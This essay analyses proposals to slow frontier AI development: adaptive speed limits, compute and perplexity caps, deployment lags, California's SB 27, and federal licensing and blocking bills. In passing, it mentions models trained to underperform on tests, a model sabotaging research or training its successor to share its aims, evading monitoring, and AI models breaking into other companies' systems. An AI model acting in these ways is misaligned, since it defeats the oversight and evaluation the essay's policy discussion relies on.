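Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 per month for each unit of scale. An unregulated firm starts at scale 16, while a capped firm starts at 1 and doubles every three months. If the technology is dangerous, everyone finds out after month seven and stops using it, but each unit of scale reached has already done irreversible harm of *H*.

| | Uncapped firm | Capped firm |
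|---|---|---|
| First-year benefit if safe | 16 × 12 = 192 | 3 + 6 + 12 + 24 = 45 |
| Benefit before use stops if dangerous | 16 × 7 = 112 | 3 + 6 + 4 = 13 |
| Harm if dangerous | 16*H* | 4*H* |
| Expected result at a 10% chance of danger | 184 − 1.6*H* | 41.8 − 0.4*H* |

The cap gives a better result when *H* is above about 118.5. This threshold is high because the technology is probably safe, and if it is, the cap forgoes 147 in benefits. At the threshold, both results are slightly negative, so a ban would be better than either on first-year figures alone. But the capped firm reaches 16 in month 13, so a second year adds 172.8 to both results. The threshold stays at 118.5, and the cap is better than a ban as long as *H* is below about 536.

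A regulator can do better by responding to evidence. If seven months pass without bad news, the technology in this example must be safe, and the regulator can let the firm go straight to 16. The expected first-year result rises to 85 − 0.4*H*, and the cap is worthwhile once *H* exceeds 82.5.

### A regulator that knows less than the firm

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) build a general theory of caps on the speed of scaling. In their model, a regulator oversees one firm, whose technology is either safe or dangerous and cannot be scaled back down. The more the firm scales it up, the more society gains if it is safe and loses if it is dangerous.

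The misaligned firm receives a payoff of *g*(*v*) when society receives *v*, where *g*(0) = 0 and *g* is increasing and convex, meaning that its slope never falls as *v* rises. For example, a firm might gain as much as society if the technology is safe but bear only a twentieth of the loss if it is dangerous. If scaling up would bring society either a gain of 10 or a loss of 100, society should stop when the chance of danger is above about 9%, but the firm would continue until it was above about 67%.

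A limit on the speed of scaling assumes that developers would otherwise scale too fast. This assumption fits a company that can't pay for a disaster. But a company that pays for all the harm it causes and gives away most of the benefit may scale too slowly, and a speed limit can't make it go faster.

Both the firm and the regulator can learn by doing, as the technology scales up, and by waiting, as time passes. Earlier models of gradual adoption allowed only one or the other. The best cap depends on which kind of learning reveals the danger. Take the first year of the example with *H* at 100:

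- If time alone reveals the danger, the regulator should forbid all use for seven months and then allow 16, for an expected result of 72.
- If the danger shows up only in use, but scale 1 is enough, the firm should stay at 1 for seven months, for a result of 69.
- If the danger shows up only once the firm has reached scale 4, doubling until month seven and then jumping to 16 gives 45. Starting at 16 gives 24.

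Some side effects appear only after both enough use and enough time, and the theory allows for this too.

The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns, what private evidence it has or exactly how misaligned it is. So the regulator works out the scale it would choose at each date *t* if it ran the technology itself, using only its own evidence. That scale, *L*ₜ, becomes the firm's limit. The firm pays nothing at or below *L*ₜ and faces an infinite penalty above it. The limit is adaptive because it depends on what the regulator has learned so far.

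### Why the limit gives the best guarantee

Under this rule, society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator ran the technology directly. No other rule can guarantee more, even one with taxes that depend on everything the firm has done.

To state this formally, let *W*(*r*, *F*, *g*) be society's expected payoff, with later periods discounted, when the regulator uses rule *r*, the firm learns in way *F*, and its preferences are *g*. Let *s* be the adaptive speed limit and *D* the most the regulator could achieve by running the technology itself. Then for every rule *r*,

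min *W*(*s*, *F*, *g*) = *D* ≥ min *W*(*r*, *F*, *g*),

where each minimum covers every way of learning and every degree of misalignment that the theory allows.

Half of the proof rests on the possibility that the firm knows no more than the regulator. In that case, the regulator could have chosen any path the firm chooses, so no rule can guarantee more than *D*.

The other half has to show that the speed limit never delivers less than *D*. A firm under the limit can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower, so Koh and Sanguanmoo need to show that a slower firm doesn't make society worse off on average. Let Δ*U* be the firm's expected gain from staying where it is instead of scaling up, and Δ*V* society's. Because *g* is convex,

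Δ*V* ≥ Δ*U* / *g*′(0),

where *g*′(0) is the slope of *g* just above zero. If the firm gains by holding back, society does too. Suppose the firm in the earlier example privately learns that the chance of danger is 70%. Holding back saves it an expected 0.5 and saves society 67.

A firm may also hold back to keep its options open in case bad news arrives later. The proof accounts for this by working backwards from the final period, where only immediate payoffs matter. In each earlier period, it adds the value of later choices and shows that the inequality still holds. It holds because a firm that starts a period at a higher scale never ends that period at a lower scale than if it had started lower.

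The strength of the guarantee depends on the regulator's information, since better evidence raises *D*. Much of this evidence can stay private. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A regulator with only that version would have to set a more cautious limit or accept more risk.

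### Why the regulator would keep to it

A regulator may announce a rule and later have good reason to change it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where a different rule for the remaining periods would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. A rule can fail this test because the firm changes its behaviour now to get an easier rule later, or because the regulator learns that the kind of firm it feared doesn't exist. The regulator may also lose its reason to follow through on the rule once the technology has grown.

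A fixed schedule of doubling every three months is not time-consistent, because in the example the regulator would want to lift it after month seven. The adaptive limit is time-consistent because at every date it is what a regulator starting afresh would choose, so the regulator doesn't have to promise in advance to keep it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive limit is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the best guarantee, apart from versions that add payments too uniform to affect anyone's choices.

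Their proof first shows that, as in their earlier paper, any rule with the best guarantee must set the same hard limit and can't make reaching it more expensive than stopping short. The remaining alternatives charge the firm less as it gets closer to the limit.

Suppose a firm pays 5 if it stays at its current scale and nothing if it moves up to the limit. It then learns that moving up would cost it 3 and society 30. The firm still moves up, because doing so saves it 2 overall. A regulator free to revise the rule would remove the difference in charges, and the firm would stay at its current scale. The original rule was therefore not time-consistent. Repeating this argument backwards from the last date and the highest scale eliminates every such charge.

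This result assumes that the regulator keeps pursuing the public's interest. A real regulator under pressure from developers could raise the limit too quickly and describe the change as a response to new evidence. An adaptive rule may make this easier, since people expect it to change.

### Measuring scale

The theory treats scale as a single number that the regulator can observe. The number of users is easy to count but leaves out internal use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggests that developers instead track perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and then set another limit. This would work much like an adaptive cap.

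OpenAI's own figures show how quickly developers might pass a fixed limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop of 0.02 used to take about eleven months and now takes less than seven weeks.

Comparing companies is harder because Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). This matters less for a speed limit than for a limit set at a fixed level, because a speed limit only requires measuring each company's rate of change.

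Equal drops in perplexity may not mean equal gains in ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, another way of expressing perplexity, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. A cap on loss could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

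Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. An auditor would spot that trick, but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and his co-authors also worry about the jump that can follow a pause. Raising the limit gradually would reduce that danger, because a sudden catch-up would break the rule. They think a perplexity limit would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing AI.

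Better measures may not solve the problem entirely. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has nothing like a temperature scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount hotter. A speed limit needs such a scale more than a pause does, because the regulator has to judge the size of each step rather than only whether a model is above a line. The regulator could cap several crude measures at once, and perhaps track how much of a developer's research is done by AI, one of the indicators in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

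### Danger without warning

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They suggest that policy action may still be some way off. They wrote this in June 2026, before that summer's disclosures about AI models breaking into other companies' systems. A record of safe scaling is reassuring only if some signs of danger would appear at a smaller scale first.

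In the example, the cap limits harm because the danger is discovered while the capped firm is at scale 4. If it were discovered in month 14, both firms would already have reached scale 16 and would cause the same harm. The public would have given up most of the first year's benefits without any reduction in harm.

A speed cap works worse when harm begins suddenly at a threshold. Suppose the technology is useful and harmless up to scale 10 and causes a disaster above it. The capped firm spends a year at scales from 1 to 8 without an accident, then doubles to 16 and causes the disaster. Smaller steps would help if the harm grew with the distance past 10, but not if any scale above 10 caused the full disaster. The theory doesn't cover this case, because in its model the harm from a dangerous technology rises with every increase in scale, starting from zero. A regulator that suspects a threshold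 needs to set a fixed limit below it until tests or theory can show what would happen above it.

A developer may also be unable to control how much more capable each new model is. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on a capability index than a model Anthropic had released two months before, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Even modest increases in scale could produce a model much more capable than anyone expected.

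Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having a model in use from the danger of creating a stronger one. The danger from use grows every month, while the danger from an advance depends only on its size. Suppose an advance adds 0.10 to the total hazard, however long it takes, and models in use add 0.02 a month. If developers make the advance in six months, the total hazard is 0.22, or about a 20% chance of catastrophe. If they take a year, it is 0.34, or about 29%, so in this example going slowly increases the risk.

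The result reverses if people use the time well. If a year of safety research halved both dangers, the chance would fall to about 16%. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold when a dangerous technology can become safe over time, as long as a larger scale does not make this easier. Society may also need time to adapt. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) gives a formula in which some gradual speed of adoption is better than instant adoption whenever the adjustment costs it avoids exceed the gains it delays.

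### Competitors outside the limit

The theory assumes one regulator and one firm. If the capped firm's customers can go to an uncapped rival, total scale is 16 from the start and the cap prevents no harm. Even if the regulator controls every firm, it has to limit their combined scale, since four firms at scale 4 would expose the public as much as one at 16.

Developers are unlikely to stop racing on their own, even if safety research speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two rival firms, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

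A foreign rival also limits how long a government can slow development. Gan considers a regulator that commits to keeping the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and delaying AI by no more than a year. In his scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months, so the regulator has 30 months. By then, safety research must have made the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which would take at least 17 months if all the developer's compute went to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

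Gan looks most closely at a policy under which developers would spend a year on safety research alone and then advance at the original pace. Because their stock of chips would have grown, advancing at that pace would take an eighth of their compute instead of half, leaving the rest for more safety research. Even if that research were only 69% as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe would be 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in his main scenario. But customers would get no service for 30 months, which few companies could survive without outside money. A version with a shorter stop disrupts service for customers much less, but it relies on safety research being as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

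## Limits on computing power and on AI used for AI research

Regulators who can't measure capability well can instead limit what developers use to increase it. A research compute cap limits the share of a developer's computing power that can go to AI research and development. A deployment lag makes a developer wait before using a new model in its own research. Both rules cover internal use, which rules on public release don't cover.

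### Three rules for American developers

The AI Futures Project proposed several such rules in August 2026. The simplest is the pause described earlier, in which developers must use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group would replace it with one of two milder rules once officials were ready to enforce them.

A rule based on minimum shares would let training continue on a small scale. Developers would have to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. The developer in the first section, which has 100,000 chips, would have to cut capability research from 60,000 chips to 5,000. Safety research would grow from 5,000 chips to 25,000, and customer use from 35,000 to 70,000.

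Developers would have to publish the safety research because a regulator would struggle to tell it from capability research. A company that used these chips to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors. The group would allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design, and would start with a 5% minimum to test whether the arrangement works. But a company that must publish its experiments may run them on less advanced systems to protect its best methods, which could make the findings less useful.

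Some of the published research would still help capabilities. The group assumes that this help would be equal to another 5% of compute, for an effective total of 10%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that uses 50% of its compute for capability research and doubles its compute every six months. The developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, and its research speed rises with the square root of the compute it uses. Under these assumptions, cutting the capability research share to 10% would lengthen the 18 months to about 28.

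Most of the slowdown would come early. At the start, research would run at 45% of full speed. By the last stage, it would run at 80% of the speed of an unrestricted developer at that stage, because the restricted developer would get there later, when it had more chips. After 14 months, 10% of its compute would be as much as the 50% it had used at the start.

The AI Futures Project thinks this is the wrong pattern because time is most valuable late in development. A regulator could tighten the shares whenever tests showed fast progress. Developers might then train their models to do badly on the tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the same tasks. The group also proposed a ban on buying AI-generated data during a pause, and it would keep that ban here because developers could otherwise disguise research as customer service.

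The other mild rule restricts models instead of chips. Developers could use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The effect depends on how much AI speeds up research. In the first section's example, the first successor takes twelve months to build, and each new generation makes research 50% faster. The table shows when the developer would finish each successor, in months from the start, for different waiting periods.

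| Successor | No wait | 14 days | 90 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 20 | 20.2 | 21 | 23 |
| Third | 25.3 | 25.6 | 27.3 | 31 |
| Fourth | 28.9 | 29.3 | 31.8 | 36.7 |

A nine-month wait doesn't delay the first successor, but it delays the second by three months and the fourth by almost eight. The AI Futures Project likewise expects progress to be faster than under minimum shares at low levels of capability and slower at high ones. If AI turned out to add little to research, the wait would barely slow progress, so people who doubt that self-improvement will take off have less reason to oppose it. The wait would also postpone a model's first opportunity to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Customers would probably get each new model before the developer's researchers did, which would give outsiders time to find problems.

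To enforce this, auditors would have to decide what counts as helping with AI research. An engineer who uses a new model to speed up the servers that answer customers may also speed up the company's experiments. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

Both mild rules leave developers with a reserve they can use once the rule ends. A developer held to 5,000 research chips could go back to 60,000 overnight when a compute cap ends, and the end of a deployment lag could let a developer's researchers immediately start using a much stronger model. Larsen and colleagues argue that such a reserve makes a rule harmful only if the rush after it ends outweighs the time already gained.

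### Keeping track of the chips

To enforce a compute cap, auditors need to know how a developer is using its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers log every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. Each developer would convert different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

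Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This would include customer service when the developer trains its models on the results. In their illustration, capability work takes 66% of a developer's compute without pacing and 20% with it.

They admit that capability work is hard to define precisely and that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating. With stronger audits, they think the error could be about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, it is tolerable under a 20% cap, but it is more than the entire 5% that the AI Futures Project's rule would let developers use for capability research.

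Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it allocates its compute, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor that allocation. According to Gan, about 6% of the company's research compute went to safety in one week of 2026.

### California's SB 27

California may be the first state to try these rules. On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists state Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor of the bill. Legislators will start considering bills in earnest on January 4, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

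Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain how the bill would work and where it might fail. They want the bill to pass, and they belong to the AI Futures Project, which advised one of its sponsors.

The main limits would apply to "very large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent over $1 billion in the past year on frontier research, including staff. Unlike the revenue test in SB 53, this definition would cover a young company that spends heavily before it has many customers. Lifland and colleagues warn that only research on models above 10²⁵ operations counts towards the $1 billion, so a company might escape the limits by moving its work to smaller models.

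| Provision | Start | Still to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the share of compute used for frontier research | April 1, 2027 | The percentage |
| Deployment lag for models above 10²⁵ operations | April 1, 2027 | The length |
| State power to set other speed limits or a minimum share for safety | July 2027 | Whether and how the state would use it |
| Independent checks of developers' reports | October 1, 2028 | |

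During the deployment lag, a developer could train the new model further, test it, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security. It couldn't use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models. The lag would restart whenever the developer changed the model's weights, so a developer that wanted to use a model for research as soon as possible would have to keep an unchanged copy.

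Developers would also publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities, how they divide their compute, and how much their employees think AI speeds up their work. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The cap depends on developers' own figures, so it is a serious weakness that for the first 18 months of the cap, nobody outside the company would have to verify them and the regulator would have no power to audit them.

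The bill measures compute in operations but lets each developer choose how to count them, so the figures could be misleading even if nobody lied. Suppose a company splits its useful work equally between research and customers, but its research chips record half as many operations for the same work. Its reported research share would be 33% instead of 50%. A company with many kinds of chips would have more room to distort its reported share this way than a company with one.

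A developer could also leave research to others. Lifland and colleagues point out that a startup could buy access to a new model and use it for AI research without any lag, and that the work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. The results might then reach the developer.

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, through court orders and fines. The maximum fine for each violation would be $1 million a day or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever was greater. The sponsors haven't chosen the percentage. At 0.1%, a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $50 million a day. A negligible percentage would leave the maximum at $1 million a day, as in the federal draft from June.

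Lifland and colleagues think the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so. They worry this would come too late, because each of them gives at least even odds that AI will surpass human AI researchers by the end of 2027. April 1 would be a very early start for a bill introduced in December, and the blanks might be filled with weak numbers.

In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill. He would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks the risk is worth taking because full self-improvement may be less than a year away. He reports that some OpenAI employees welcomed the bill, while the commentator Roon had doubts about using shares of compute as a limit.

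### Why compute thresholds miss capable models

The biggest loophole in SB 27 is its exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. A developer could train a new model just below the threshold and use it for research the same day. The lag on using larger models for research would be pointless if that new model were better than the older, larger ones the developer was allowed to use.

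If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every four and a half months, a new model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations would match one trained nine months earlier with almost four times as many. Lifland and colleagues think progress is probably already fast enough for small new models to beat the older models allowed under a lag of several months. They want legislators to remove or revise the exemption, which might also let developers avoid the compute cap by doing all their research with small models.

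In December, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. California's existing law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, so it would not treat those models as frontier models.

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from better methods, and AI is starting to help find them. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to make capabilities advance faster even if training runs don't grow much. He says that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute would miss some capable models if used alone, and that it left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He argues that regulators should also consider what models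 can do and how much AI speeds up research.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic's training is more efficient. But a lower threshold may not stay useful for long. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every four and a half months, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

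The disclosures also complicate international agreements that rely on monitoring the largest groups of chips. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that smaller, unmonitored groups may soon be dangerous, if they aren't already. Vladimir Nesov replied that a statement about "most" Claude models need not cover the biggest ones. Mythos and Fable may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, so compute could still identify the very strongest models.

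Perplexity, the alternative discussed in the previous section, can rank models in the wrong order because it leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on a capability index. According to oaoage, GPT-4.5 scored only 137, despite having a clearly lower loss than o3. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

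Anthropic would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination is harder to write into a statute than a single number, but it would also be harder for a developer to game.

Compute still matters, because researchers need chips to discover better methods as well as to train large models. A cap on all of a developer's research compute should therefore hold up better than a threshold for individual training runs, provided it also covers work on small models.

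### Who should pay for safety research

If a regulator requires more compute for safety, the developer has to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two options in a model where the developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% in serving customers.

If customers give up the compute, new models arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If capability research gives it up, safety researchers have more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models and existing models stay in use longer, which adds some risk each month. Halving the research share, for example, would extend the 18-month period by about four months.

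Whether extra safety compute should come only from customers or also from capability research depends mainly on what happens to the research chips once the developer reaches the final level of capability. Delay harms customers much more if they can use those chips afterward than if they can't. Gan calculates a funding threshold of 63.5%. When customers can use more than that share of compute after the work is finished, taking the extra safety compute from them does less harm than taking it from capability research. Below that share, capability research should contribute as well.

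To compare the two sources, Gan calculates how much each reduces *H*, the total hazard over the period, for each unit of service that customers lose. Taking compute from customers reduces it by 0.084. Taking it from research reduces it by 0.062 if customers can later use all the research chips, and by 0.111 if they can use none of them. The chance of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

Gan's regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have received during the 18 months, or about two months of service. At a constant rate, this would allow the safety share of compute to rise from 5% to almost 15%, while the customer share fell from 45% to 35%. Using more of the safety compute early works better, because what researchers learn early protects people from then on.

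With this timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from a starting risk of 25% to 14%. In both cases, the extra safety research removes about half of the total hazard. Letting the regulator cut capability research too would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point.

Like Gan's earlier figures, these are conditional scenarios, not estimates of the real danger. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research is less productive, the same compute will lower the risk less. The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, and that the developer follows the rule and has no interests of its own.

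Several changes would make taking compute from capability research a smaller loss than taking it from customers. The research chips might be poorly suited to serving customers, a possibility Anthropic mentions in its S-1. Safety researchers might learn mostly from studying models already in use, so time would help them more than chips. A regulator might also ask customers to give up much more. Each further chip matters more to customers as they keep less compute, and if they have to give up 34.5% of their service, taking compute from research is the smaller loss whatever happens to the chips afterwards.

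The answer also reverses if capability research initially takes more than about 64% of compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute should come from research. The 73% probably overstates capability research's share, because it also includes safety research and free use. Still, a real developer may be closer to the 64% threshold than the 50/5/45 split suggests. That would support the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, under which all the extra safety compute comes from capability research and customers also get more.

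### Amodei's waiting period

In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement and pace the frontier as a whole. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Such a law would leave room for SB 27.

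The speed limit would be a deployment lag of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the lag substantially. The AI Futures Project's nine months is three times the upper end of Amodei's range. In the example above, a 90-day lag delays the fourth successor by about three months.

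Anthropic will wait only 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly weak. He assumes that six more generations of models would put AI beyond Anthropic's control and that all progress stops during each wait, which gives a total delay of 84 days. This overestimates the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. In one example, each 14-day wait delays the successor by less than five days. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should delay as much as it can, whatever its competitors do.

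Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a small first step. A trial could at least show whether a company can keep a new model out of its research and how much work that disrupts. Anthropic also made a larger sacrifice by postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors apparently didn't panic over the six-week delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

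Sceptics of a speed limit on self-improvement object that nobody has an enforceable definition of self-improvement. Amodei concedes that the term covers a broad spectrum. At one end, developers have used AI for years to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model could build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. A law against "self-improvement" might therefore ban ordinary programming, or ban only the extreme case and take effect too late.

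A waiting period avoids some of this problem because it applies to every use of a new model in capability research, however small. But someone still has to decide which research improves capabilities and which models are "significantly" better than the last. Anthropic decides both in its own experiment. SB 27 replaces the second judgment with a count of operations, which is easier to check but creates the loophole for small models. It also lists what a developer may do with a new model during the lag, so an auditor can start by checking whether a job is on the list. Lifland and colleagues think even this wording may be too vague to enforce.

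Dean and Larsen's system would log which AI agent started each research job, so an auditor could find a new model running experiments without judging anyone's intentions. The logs wouldn't show whether an employee had asked the public version of the model for an idea at home and then tested the idea at work.

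## Licences, powers to block a release, and inspection

An auditor who catches a developer breaking a compute cap can report it, but somebody else needs the power to stop the developer. Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until an official approves it. Under a blocking power, the developer may release the model unless an official forbids it, and the official can also order the withdrawal of a model already in use. If the law only sets standards, the developer decides whether it meets them, and the government can punish it if it decides wrongly.

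### Who has to prove what

Under a licensing system, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough, whereas a government with a blocking power has to show that the model is dangerous. A duty to meet standards requires no proof before release, but a regulator that wants to impose a fine must prove afterwards that the developer fell short, usually from the developer's own records.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose developers finish 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and tests are conclusive for half of each group. That leaves 5 dangerous models and 45 safe ones that officials can't tell apart. A licensing system holds back all 50, while a blocking power lets all 50 through. If each six-month delay costs the public 5 billion dollars, as in the earlier example, licensing costs 250 billion dollars. If developers use the delay to find and fix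 the dangerous models, licensing is worthwhile when each of those 5 would have done more than 50 billion dollars of harm.

A deadline can weaken a licensing requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan for pre-release testing that would let developers release a model if the testing agency missed its deadline. Developers would then have to wait for testing only on as many models as the agency had the staff to assess in time. If developers finished 20 models a year and the agency could assess 12, they could release the other 8 untested.

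Legislators can combine these tools. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks in September between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Under the terms they discussed, developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. A duty of care is a loose standard, because a court decides after the event what the company should have done. The power to block models is for cases where a court ruling after the event would come too late.

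A developer also has to be able to obey an order to stop. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Such an order would not affect published or stolen weights.

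### Models, uses or companies

A law also has to say what it regulates, which can be particular models, particular uses of AI, or the companies that build the most powerful systems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for concentrating on the companies.

Rules on uses would apply to a bank that uses AI to approve loans, for example. Supporters of such rules say they leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that they can be more burdensome than rules on models, because every business that adopts AI has to comply and some will decide not to adopt it. Rules on uses also do little about a model that is dangerous before it has any customers.

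Rules on models usually depend on training compute, and Ball and Ramakrishnan show how quickly such rules can fail. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks when given more time. Its smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold but could beat many frontier models at coding. A law based only on training compute doesn't account for the compute a model uses to reason.

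Even training compute is hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier point, and a law has to say whether the extra operations count. Future models may keep learning after release. A model above the threshold might also produce a better design for a model below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer all of these questions, but different states might answer them differently, so one state's law might cover a model that an almost identical law in another state does not.

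They would instead apply the law to any company whose annual spending on AI research, or on compute, exceeds a set amount. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as whole companies, because these companies' products change quickly. Under such a law, an AI regulator could look at everything a developer does, including how it guards its research secrets and whether it watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. This approach suits internal deployment, since officials wouldn't have to decide whether each new model fell within the law.

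Spending is also only a rough guide to danger. If better methods halved the cost of a given ability every four and a half months, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $25 million in two years. A small company could then build it without being covered by the law. But the regulator would have had two years to study that ability at the large companies and, if the ability proved dangerous, could write a narrower rule for everyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses will still have a role. They leave open how strict the rules on companies should be, and think the main task for now is to give the government and the public better evidence about the risks.

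### Three federal proposals

Congress has three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government some power to stop dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
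| Applies to | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for larger companies | Advanced models | Frontier models |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Power to stop a model | Suspension if a catastrophe is imminent | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Internal use | Large developers report the risks | Approval applies to release | Tests come before internal use |
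| Power over pace | No specific power | No specific power | Limits on growth in capabilities or in what goes into building them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act's threshold, suspension power and reporting rule come from the version that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

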